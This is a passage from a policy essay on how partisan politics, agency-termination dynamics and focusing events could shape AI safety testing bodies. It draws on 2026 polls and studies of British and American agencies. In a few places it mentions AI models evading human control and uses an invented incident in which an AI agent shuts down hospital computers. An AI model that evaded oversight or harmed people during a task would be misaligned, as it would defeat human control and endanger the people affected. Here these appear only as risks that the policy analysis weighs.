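The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem, meaning the committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that normally handle a subject. AI can fit into many subsystems, so advocates can choose one where the parties get along, a tactic the researchers call subsystem shopping. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another fight about criminal justice. In Idaho, a civil liberties lobbyist helped legislators see the bill as a matter of how government uses technology by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in Medicaid, its health programme for poor people.

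Some of the early agreement was shallower than the votes suggest. Jacobson and colleagues call it a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a weak notification rule as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans could accept it because it implicitly endorsed the use of AI and might prevent a tougher one.

Agreement narrowed as legislators proposed stronger rules and as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had positions. AI developers, whose early lobbying had been scattered, also became better organised. The case studies end in 2022, so the researchers rely on newer polls and federal events for later years. However, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found some signs that party differences shrank between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a majority of Republican local policymakers came to support regulation over that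 period.

It is also hard to say how much each trigger mattered. The two Colorado bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and the rules they proposed, so any of these could explain the votes. The facial recognition bill imposed a stricter rule than the insurance bill and still won more Republican support, which shows that a strict rule does not guarantee a party split. Because the study includes only bills that passed, it leaves out any that failed because of a partisan fight.

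None of these laws concerned frontier AI, but the triggers give some idea of what to expect. Neither party has a traditional position on engineered pathogens or on models that evade human control, and testing is a fairly light form of regulation. A bill that only required tests for these risks should be relatively easy for both parties to accept. If it also required tests for racial bias, or let an agency block a model's release, it would probably divide them along familiar lines.

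### Risk, regulation and China

By late 2026, American voters disagreed much more about some parts of AI safety than about others. The AP-NORC Center conducted the largest recent poll with party figures, surveying 2,140 adults on September 24–28. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15, 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

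The table adds results from *Trump and AI*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, and a Fox News poll of voters in May. The Annenberg survey covered 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Politico's figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and the others are for Democrats and Republicans.

| View | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
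|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety should come before innovation** | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| **At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity** | Politico | 70% | 60% |
| **AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks** | Politico | 58% | 44% |
| **AI is developing too fast** | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% |
| **Government has done too little to regulate AI** | Annenberg | 77% | 53% |
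| **The US should coordinate with other countries on AI** | Fox News | About 60% | About 40% |

Voters were closest on whether AI is dangerous. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found an even smaller gap, with about 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats seeing AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The gap was wider on the pace of development and on regulation, though majorities of both parties still thought that AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it. A pause had majority support only among Harris voters. Working with other countries was the only issue on which most Democrats and most Republicans wanted opposite things.

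The wording of these questions limits what the answers show. AP-NORC asked about speed, and a person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills without having thought about extinction. Politico's question about a pause combined two ideas, so some people may have chosen the pause mainly because they saw no need for better AI.

Support for regulation also depends on how specific the proposal is. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,074 likely voters on September 16–17 and 20, asked only whether the government needs to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market. It found that 64% chose regulation, up from 61% in March, and 26% chose the free market. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about a more specific proposal, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards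 even if this slowed development. Support was higher, at 86%, and only 9% were opposed. Even if every opponent was a Republican, most Republicans did not oppose the proposal.

Competition with China is a more promising subject than human control of AI for a politician who wants to divide voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to do so. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the public in the Politico poll was also split over whether to slow down if this meant falling behind, and that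 Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead.

Voters answer differently when the question is softer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks over rapid development that kept the country ahead of rivals such as China. The careful option sounds attractive, and its wording doesn't mention losing to those rivals. Politicians who oppose safety rules will probably mention losing often, because it lets them argue against the rules without claiming that AI is harmless, which few of their own voters believe.

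### Neither party owns the issue yet

Polls in 2026 differed on which party Americans trusted more on AI. Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" in September. A New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small edge, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Democrats led 42% to 29% among registered voters.

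Much of the variation probably comes from the answer options. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only if people volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose Democrats and 21% chose Republicans. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. The Democratic lead in Quinnipiac's poll may therefore come largely from people who trust neither party but lean towards one when pressed.

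Survey questions that name politicians produce a much larger partisan divide. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said that she would. That 65-point gap is nearly three times the gap in the same survey on whether the government had regulated AI too little. It was still the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Voters who roughly agree on a policy can still disagree sharply about who should carry it out, so a leader who attaches a name to the policy may turn a small disagreement about the policy into a large one about the leader.

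So far voters have given leaders only a modest reason to do this. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Warnings about runaway AI systems became more prominent in September, so that share may have risen since. A Quinnipiac poll that month found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, which gives both parties a reason to promise them. A party that expects to win few votes by opposing guardrails may still oppose them to please donors or its president.

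### What a party fight keeps and what it costs

Polarization protects safety policy from neglect. When one party defends a testing programme and the other attacks it, every proposed cut produces a speech, a vote and usually a news story. People outside government then learn about the cut, although they may learn more about the quarrel than about the tests. They may not act on what they learn. Battiston and colleagues found that a fictitious politician's statements about AI did not make people more willing to sign petitions, but that politician had no party or opponent.

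A party that campaigns for safety also drafts bills, finds sponsors and answers objections from companies. This work takes months, which a government may not have after an incident. But a party that knows its bill cannot pass may write it to embarrass its opponents, and include provisions they could never accept. Such a bill would need substantial rewriting before it could attract votes from both sides.

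The supporting party also has a reason to investigate, since any failure by a hostile government helps it at the next election. It can demand test results, call former evaluators as witnesses and ask why a minister ignored a warning. How much it finds depends on its powers. In the US Congress, the majority party generally controls committee subpoenas, so a party that loses both houses has few means of compelling anyone to answer.

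A party fight over AI safety creates a bloc of politicians who have promised their voters to oppose safety rules. A legislator in that bloc who privately supports model testing may face a challenger for the party's nomination after voting for it. In a retreat by consensus, the same legislator could support testing at almost no political risk.

Experts can lose their influence too. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republican legislators were less inclined than Democrats to listen to academics on AI in general, but equally willing to consult them on specific ethical and security questions. Legislators may become less willing to consult researchers who appear only beside the other party's politicians. In Zaller's theory, people reject messages they recognise as coming from the other side, so half the public could reject an accurate warning from a safety body because of who had been defending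 that body. The warning might still persuade officials who see the classified evidence.

Finally, the opposing party may promise to repeal whatever its rivals pass. Republicans campaigned for years on repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In 2017 they held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Their last repeal bill that summer failed in the Senate by one vote, but Congress later cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. There have been similar reversals in American climate policy. Even an unsuccessful promise of repeal can weaken a rule, because a company that expects the rule to disappear in two years has less reason to hire people to comply with it.

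How hard it is for a party to change its position depends heavily on what the parties disagree about. A party that has opposed testing rules because they might help China can support them after an incident by arguing that circumstances have changed, or that secure models are a national advantage. A party that had told its voters the danger was invented would find it much harder to change position. In late 2026 most Republican voters still believed in the danger, so their leaders could change position on regulation without first persuading them it was real.

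## What happens to a safety body while it is out of favour

A party that cannot repeal a safety law can still damage the body that carries it out, and parties that have lost interest can damage it by doing nothing. The government may abolish the body or convert it to another purpose, such as helping companies sell AI. It may leave the body's rules and tests unchanged as the technology changes, which is called policy drift. Or it may hollow the body out, keeping its name and official task while it loses its staff or independence.

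The idea of drift comes mainly from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he asked why social programmes protected Americans less than before, although conservatives had repealed very few of them. He argued that opponents often only have to block updates. For example, the federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress then left it there for well over a decade. As prices rose, it bought less without anyone voting to cut it.

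Hacker expected the kind of change to depend on how hard it is to alter a policy formally and how much discretion officials have within it. If formal change is easy, opponents can abolish the policy. If it is hard, they can convert the policy when officials have enough discretion, and let it drift when they don't. The invented Model Testing Office fits this fairly well. The minister partly converted the version inside the ministry, while the statutory version drifted because its act did not cover cyberattacks.

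Each fate affects a different measure of recoverability first.

| Fate | What usually falls first | What restoring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Abolition** | Legal basis, along with any agreements with companies | A new law or ministerial decision, then new staff and new agreements |
| **Conversion** | Expertise in testing for dangers | New instructions, which can take a day, and retraining or hiring, which takes months |
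| **Drift** | Speed of action after a shock | New tests, and often a change in the law |
| **Hollowing out** | Staff, or independence from ministers | Hiring in competition with AI companies, or a new reporting line |

A recent conversion is probably the easiest to reverse, because the body still has a budget and staff the companies know. After a few years, most of its testers will have left or be out of practice. Drift can also be easy to repair, but someone has to notice it first. Abolition takes the most work to undo, though everyone can see that it has happened.

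### American agencies are not immortal

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 American government agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59% (the article prints 62%). Political scientists had long thought that government agencies hardly ever died. The best-known study, from 1976, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so it missed any that the government created and closed in between. Lewis avoided this problem by following individual agencies over time.

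Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Lewis then estimated how various conditions affected an agency's hazard, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then.

An agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The hazard rose most, by 236%, when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's founding and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute had about half the hazard of those created by executive action.

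These figures support the view that polarization endangers safety bodies, but Lewis inferred hostility from party labels. Some agencies ended for reasons that had little to do with party. In wartime, for instance, the hazard of termination was about two and a half times as high, because presidents reorganised the government to fight.

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracks programmes instead of agencies. It covers every domestic programme that the federal government established between 1971 and 2003, and separates those that ended from those that Congress restructured, merged or renamed. A Congress was most likely to end, transform or cut a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

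Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to laws after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme has a four to five percent chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, the chance is between a third and two-fifths. The British and American AI institutes, which date from 2023 and 2024, are still in this period.

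### In Britain, ministers matter more than parties

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, expected party turnover to be even more dangerous for public bodies in Britain, where a government with a solid majority faces few obstacles. They studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. For each year, they measured how far the current government stood from the one that founded the body, using a left–right scale based on budget speeches.

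The distance made no difference. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the hazard by 1.001, with a margin of error of about 12% in either direction. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that parties may hold back because they fear retaliation when they lose office, or that agencies adapt to each new government just enough to be left alone. An AI testing body that survived by adapting would count as a success in their data even if it had dropped the tests that ministers disliked.

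A body's purpose mattered more. Regulators were closed at about half the rate of bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups, perhaps because investors would see closing a regulator as a broken promise. AISI is not a regulator, so it may not have this protection.

*Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) studies a single large cull of public bodies. In 2010 a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats reviewed 901 of them and said it would keep those that did precise technical work, needed to be impartial in distributing public money, or had to establish facts independently of politicians. A testing institute would meet at least two of these criteria. But a parliamentary committee found that the government had applied the criteria inconsistently, and in some cases may not have applied them at all. Advisory bodies, mostly expert panels with little money or staff of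 their own, were nearly five times less likely to survive than other types. Whether Labour or the Conservatives had founded a body made no significant difference to its survival.

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examines what happened between 1989 and 2012 to executive agencies, the units that deliver most central government services. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no safer, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government budget were somewhat safer.

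These results are compatible, because a new British minister often belongs to the same party as the previous one but still wants a visible achievement. A safety body can therefore be at risk even when no party opposes it. Publicity may not protect it. Bertelli and Sinclair found in *Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information* that the fate of British agencies became harder to predict as the media mentioned them more.

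### What survives a closure

Closing an agency rarely ends its work. James, Moseley and colleagues (2011), in *Agencification in the UK*, traced about 131 executive agencies that British governments ended between 1988 and 2010. Ministers merged 37% of them into new agencies and handed the functions of another 26% to a department or other public body. They eliminated the functions entirely in only 2% of cases.

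Staff often keep their government careers after their agency is closed. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober, 2020) used 200 million American personnel records from 1974 to 2016 to follow people whose agencies Congress had closed for serving special interests. Compared with similar federal employees, they were usually no more likely to leave government and earned no less. Some did very well, such as the staff of the small office that regulated trading in grain futures. After critics attacked the office, Congress replaced it in 1974 with a stronger commission and moved the staff there.

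The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, is an exception. In the late 1970s it was becoming more effective, and the industry lobbied against it. Its opponents in Congress said they were only "mothballing" it until the next war, and the Senate passed a bill that would have let the president revive it in an emergency. The opponents assumed a restart would be cheap because the Defense Department had at least 15,000 people working on contracts. The board's supporters thought its few hundred employees knew things the government could not easily relearn. Congress let the board's funding run out in 1979, and the staff lost their jobs.

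A minister who closes an AI testing body and promises to reopen it if necessary assumes that staff will be available, but no ministry has thousands of model evaluators in reserve. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, is a comparable case. A new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019, after the office had gone 24 years without staff, the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out.

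How a government closes a body also affects what it can restore later. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that British ministers and officials get little guidance on abolishing public bodies, although the country has closed hundreds in a decade. If a testing body closed, somebody would have to decide who keeps the test questions, software and confidential results. If nobody does, a successor may have to rebuild tests the government has already paid for.

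### Why some reforms gain defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examines why some American reforms lasted and others unravelled. He argues that a reform lasts when it weakens the groups that benefited from the old rules and leads others to invest in the new ones. Airline deregulation did both. After 1978, new airlines entered the market and older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Congress also closed the board that had set fares, so airlines that wanted the old protection back had no agency to lobby.

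The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed with broad support from both parties. It removed many exemptions in exchange for lower rates, but members of Congress still had the same reasons to grant favours. Few people had arranged their affairs around the simpler tax code, and Congress soon began adding exemptions again.

AI testing currently looks more like tax reform than airline deregulation. Its main benefit is preventing some disasters, and nobody knows which voters would have been the victims. A government that wanted testing to last could give businesses reasons to rely on it. Insurers might use the results to set prices, and hospitals might buy only models that had passed. They would then complain if testing stopped, whichever party was in power.

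Outside users who defend a safety body have their own interests, however. A hospital cares much more about whether a model leaks patient records than whether it could help someone build a pathogen. AI companies that advertise their test results might defend the testing body while pressing it to keep the tests easy. Outside users could therefore protect the body but let parts of its work drift from its purpose.

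### Hostility and neglect

Polarization is the main reason a safety body might be abolished, at least in the United States. A hostile party has told its voters that the body is a mistake, so closing it fulfils a promise. The risk is greatest when that party controls both the presidency and Congress, and it is lower if the body is established by statute.

Even a hostile party may stop short of abolishing a safety body. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that politicians hesitate to close agencies because closure is irreversible and replacements are expensive. Cutting staff or removing a function carries less risk. A Labour government founded Britain's Food Standards Agency in 2000, and according to Greasley and Hanretty, press reports in 2010 suggested that the new coalition might abolish it. The coalition kept the agency but moved food labelling and authenticity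 checks to ministries. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

Neglect by all parties is more likely to lead to conversion, drift or a slow loss of staff than to closure. Nobody gains much by spending parliamentary time on closing a small institute that voters have never heard of. But a minister who needs staff for a new growth programme may take them from the institute, and nobody will object. This follows more from Hacker's argument than from the survival studies. Those studies record when bodies end but mostly don't cover what the survivors do, so a body that has tested nothing for five years could still count as surviving in all of their datasets.

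Agreement between parties can also lead to a body's abolition. According to Diamond's *A bonfire of the quangos?*, politicians from almost every side, including a former Conservative health secretary and a Reform MP, praised Labour health secretary Wes Streeting's decision to abolish NHS England, which ran the English health service. But NHS England was large and well known, and closing it let a minister claim to be cutting bureaucracy. A minister would get much less credit for closing a testing institute.

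After a hostile party closes a safety body, the body's supporters can plan its return. Legal Planet, an American environmental law blog, has published a plan for rebuilding federal agencies in 2029 with the help of people who know how government works. If both parties have neglected a body for years, there may be no plan to revive it, though there may also be no party that has promised to block one.

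### Security and growth labels

Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and the American one adopted "Standards and Innovation", which suited what their governments wanted at the time. Such names might attract money, but they probably do little to keep a body out of party politics. The US Department of Homeland Security had wide support from both parties when Congress created it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tevi Troy, a presidential historian who served in the George W. Bush administration, notes that Democrats later became harsh critics of it, especially of how it enforced immigration law. The parties already disagreed about immigration, and having "security" in its name did not keep the department out of that dispute.

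A security label can also change which dangers a body studies. Hackers, terrorists and hostile states are clearly security threats, while models that evade human control are a less obvious fit, though a determined director could argue for including them. Security bodies also tend to keep more of their findings secret. Secrecy may be necessary for tests involving pathogens, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice that other tests have stopped.

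A growth label carries a different risk, the loss of public trust. Britain's old agriculture ministry was responsible both for promoting farming and for keeping food safe. After scares over salmonella in eggs, E. coli and mad cow disease, the public no longer trusted it to do both, and farmers and food companies suffered as a result. The government created the Food Standards Agency partly to separate the two jobs. An AI safety body that also promotes the industry may be safer from budget cuts in quiet years, but after an accident people would have good reason to doubt its reassurances.

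Greasley and Hanretty argue that a renamed agency has to rebuild trust from the start, because people attach trust to a particular named agency. That seems too strong for AISI, which kept its initials and most of its relationships. Companies that have worked with the same testers for years are unlikely to stop trusting them because the institute's name changed. The public and foreign governments know the institute less well and may read more into the change.

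### How a small testing body differs

The British studies count only executive agencies and other public bodies with a recognised separate status, but AISI is a directorate inside a department. The closure of a directorate may never appear on an official list, so the British findings could understate the danger.

The comparison is most doubtful for staff. The employees Libgober studied mostly had careers in government and could move to another office when theirs closed. A model evaluator can move to an AI company for much higher pay, perhaps at the first sign that the work is losing support. Petrovsky, James and colleagues found that British agencies had more trouble keeping chief executives hired from outside government, but found no evidence that a change of political control drove chief executives out. If evaluators behave similarly, a testing body may lose them to better jobs even under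 a friendly government. Evaluators who stay in government but move to unrelated work, such as in a tax office, would also be of little help after an AI incident.

Access to models may also fall before anything formally changes. A factory inspector still has a legal right of entry when ministers have lost interest, but if a testing body relies on voluntary cooperation, a company can start sending models later or answering fewer questions without breaking any rule. Access may also return faster than staff do, because the companies still have the models. The interruption to AISI's access in September 2026 lasted only 17 days.

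Drift is much faster in AI than in most of the fields that political scientists have studied. A fixed minimum wage loses a few percent of its value to inflation in a typical year. Within a few years, AI companies have moved from chatbots to systems that work by themselves for days, and a test designed for chatbots may reveal little about these newer systems. A neglected testing body could keep its full staff and budget and still fall behind before the next election.

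A safety body's small size could at least make it cheap to restore, since a national government can easily afford to double a budget of $10 million or $20 million a year. But a government that waited for an incident before hiring evaluators would have to compete for them with every AI company alarmed by the same incident.

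## How an incident or a jump in AI capability leads to new policy

After an AI incident, a government may want to rebuild a testing body it has neglected or write rules it had put off. For that to happen, officials have to notice the event and roughly agree on its cause. Someone also needs to have a workable proposal, and a politician with enough power has to adopt it and get it enacted. Retreat by consensus and partisan polarization tend to block different steps in this process.

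### From event to law

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington to find out why governments take up some problems and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly independent "streams" of activity, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In the problem stream, people come to think policymakers should deal with a situation, sometimes because of a major event. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood affect what politicians will accept.

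Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period in which the three streams meet. An advocate has often written the proposal years earlier and is waiting for a problem to attach it to. If nobody has a proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. Congress had been stuck on oil spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland connects with the accident's intangible effects and an already polarized debate about nuclear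 power.

The effects of visibility and existing conflict are hard to separate. Television crews could film oil-covered birds but not radiation, so Three Mile Island might have led to less policy change than the oil spill even without a dispute over nuclear power. Supporters and critics of nuclear power also did not divide neatly by party. The comparison is still useful for AI because an AI incident could be as hard to see as radiation and could happen during a partisan fight.

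Kingdon found that crises influenced transport policy more than health policy. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he explained this partly by how visible events were and how concentrated their effects. A plane crash kills many people in one place, while poor medical care kills them one at a time. An AI agent that shut down every hospital in a city would resemble the plane crash. A model that gave slightly dangerous medical advice to millions of people could do more harm without causing a focusing event.

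A jump in capability is even harder to notice, because nobody has been hurt and the company that trained the model usually knows about it first. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out that focusing events can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones, so a jump in capability could open a policy window. But somebody has to explain the danger behind a test result in a way that legislators can picture. A safety body is well placed to do this. If it has lost its testers, ministers have to rely on the company, which may have commercial reasons to make its model sound safer or more powerful than it is.

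Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policies can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. As in Culpepper's quiet politics, a small group controls a subject while few people care about it. When attention rises, outside politicians and campaigners get involved, and they may want quite different policies. One would expect a similar pattern after a retreat by consensus, with little response to a series of small warnings and then a large response to a disaster.

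The table sets out what each kind of retreat is likely to do to the five steps.

| Step | Retreat by consensus | Partisan polarization |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | A weakened safety body may miss the event, and the opposition does not ask about it | The party that supports safety policy publicises the event |
| **Agreement on cause** | Politicians have few positions to defend, but may accept a convenient explanation | The parties blame different people |
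| **Available proposal** | Old drafts may be out of date | A bill exists, though the other party may find it unacceptable |
| **Sponsor with power** | Unlikely after a warning, likely after a disaster | Likely if the supporting party is in office |
| **Enactment** | Fast once ministers want it | Depends on the majority, and the other party may promise repeal |

### Agreeing on the facts but not on blame

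A serious incident might persuade both parties' supporters that AI is dangerous and still not produce a law, because they may disagree about whose fault it was. *Perceiving the Unobservable* (Bisgaard, 2016) describes such a disagreement in Britain during the financial crisis, using monthly surveys from 2004 to 2010, when Labour was in government. Labour supporters had been much more positive about the economy than Conservatives, but after the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, both groups came to agree that the economy was getting worse.

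Conservative and Labour supporters then disagreed more about who was responsible. The surveys asked what affected the British economy most, with the British government as one possible answer. As the economy declined, Conservative supporters became more likely to choose that answer and Labour supporters less likely.

*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four experiments in the United States and Denmark in which participants read either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, but credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news. Credible arguments about who was responsible made little difference. In the American experiment, which had 1,310 participants, one argument held Barack Obama responsible because a president can easily change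 government spending. Democrats found it much more convincing when the economic news was good, and Republicans when it was bad.

Some of this may be reasonable, because a person with good grounds for thinking a government competent should look for other explanations when something goes wrong, as they would if a careful driver crashed. But whether voters are protecting their party or applying what they already believe about it, better evidence about the incident may not bring them to agree on who should have prevented it.

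Suppose again that the invented hospital attack has happened, and that everyone accepts an AI agent carried it out. Government supporters blame the hospitals for using old software, which would be a reason to spend money on hospital computers. Opposition supporters blame the minister who cut the testing budget, which would be a reason to make model testing compulsory. Both explanations could be correct, and a sensible government would then do both, but each party has a reason to support only the remedy that embarrasses its opponents.

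Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell called such disputes framing contests in *Crisis Exploitation* (2009). After a crisis, some people describe it as an unfortunate accident that requires no change in policy. Others see a threat to arrangements that basically work, and defend the people who run them. Critics see proof that the arrangements have failed and an opportunity to replace them. Boin and 't Hart argue in *From Crisis to Reform* (2022) that the result of this contest shapes the prospects for reform, and that many crises lead to none.

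In a polarized country, the parties are likely to have their explanations ready before an incident happens. After a retreat by consensus, the cause may go undisputed because nobody prominent is trying to show that the accident was more than bad luck. The first official explanation can then remain accepted even if there is very little evidence for it.

Party leaders can sometimes close a gap in opinion between their supporters and everyone else. In May 2010 Denmark's centre-right government, which had not been treating the budget deficit as a problem, proposed spending cuts and began calling the deficit a serious danger. Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus found that the government's supporters adopted its new view, and that the difference between them and opposition supporters disappeared. A party leader who accepted that an AI incident had revealed a real danger might have the same effect. However,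 changing position on a deficit is easier than admitting that opponents were right about an accident.

### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Even a minister who understands a warning may gain little from acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the country's 3,141 counties. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection.

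Healy and Malhotra found that federal disaster relief won votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On average, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, even though they estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

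The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person over the same period, although it rose to $3.55 if one includes grants to firefighters, most of which were meant for terrorism preparedness.

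Voters may have favored relief over preparedness because relief often consists of money for particular people. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, but not relief that a whole community shared, such as money for clearing debris. Voters do not seem to have ignored preparedness only because its benefits arrive after the politician has left office, since projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either.

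AI testing looks like a poor way to win votes by this standard, because voters receive no money from it. After an attack on hospital computers, a minister might gain more votes by compensating patients than by hiring evaluators. Compensation would be a quick and generous response, but it would not make another attack less likely.

The comparison is imperfect because Americans know what a flood looks like and mostly agree that the government should help flood victims, but they have little experience of AI disasters. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, so the next project may be less valuable.

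### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

British building safety shows what can happen when no one powerful takes up a warning. On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. It was also a warning to the government about a danger that could kill many more, because burning debris had carried the fire down the outside of the building as well as up.

The department responsible for building rules asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing and research organisation, to check the rules and Approved Document B, the official fire safety guidance, for faults. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says that eleven days after the Grenfell fire, the official in charge of the guidance said he did not think it needed changing. Two weeks later he told BRE that it did not need to visit the building again.

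BRE had not yet tested the panels on the outside walls or begun to review the guidance. It tested the panels that November for the police and the fire brigade, and they performed so badly that its staff feared another test might damage their equipment. The inquiry found the decision to stop the investigation premature and hard to understand. The chief fire adviser, Ken Knight, had meanwhile told the minister that the spread of fire over external walls was not a significant problem. He later told the inquiry that he had considered the fire's downward spread "very much a one-off".

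The inquests gave the government its next opportunity. The coroner, Kirkham (2013), wrote to the minister, Eric Pickles, on 28 March, nearly four years after the fire. Apps explains that the recommendations included a review of Approved Document B and that the law gave Pickles 56 days to reply. Pickles (2013) replied after 53. Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as ‘disproportionate’ in 2013 repeated in Grenfell Tower* reports that he promised several actions but refused to require owners of tall buildings to keep information for firefighters on site. The Grenfell inquiry later recommended the same requirement.

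An all-party group of members of Parliament on fire safety kept pressing for action, but it had no power to change the guidance. Inside Housing reports that the group warned ministers more than 14 times to deal with the coroner's recommendations quickly. The inquiry criticised three ministers for failing to engage with the group: Stephen Williams, a Liberal Democrat, and James Wharton and Gavin Barwell, both Conservatives. In the inquiry's words, "Correspondence was lost, important matters were ignored".

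Fires in several tall buildings in the United Arab Emirates in 2012 and 2013, and again in 2015 and 2016, were further warnings. Officials believed that Britain had stricter rules and that British builders were not using the same aluminium panels with a plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the department could have discovered by July 2014 that these panels were in widespread use. From 2012 the department forbade BRE to recommend changes to the rules or guidance, and BRE chose not to give advice that it knew would be unwelcome.

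On 14 June 2017, fire spread over panels of this kind at Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. The government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new high-rise homes the following year. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, which Human Focus' *Grenfell Report* calls the most significant change to building and fire safety law in more than 50 years. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) said that ministers were still carrying out the Grenfell inquiry's recommendations, which included another review of Approved Document B.

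This history fits a retreat by consensus fairly well. Labour was in office when officials stopped the first investigation, and ministers from both coalition parties failed to follow up the coroner's letter. But the parties differed. The inquiry criticised the government's enthusiasm for deregulation after 2010, and a Labour government might have given the coroner a more useful answer. The government has also disputed that it ignored the warning, and Greenhalgh told Parliament that the department had "considered and acted on" the recommendations (*Buildings*, 2021).

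Agreement about the cause came much more easily than in the invented hospital attack. No party offered a rival explanation, so officials could settle on a cause before investigators had tested the panels. A hostile opposition might have exaggerated the danger or blamed the wrong minister, but it would probably also have asked why the investigation had stopped.

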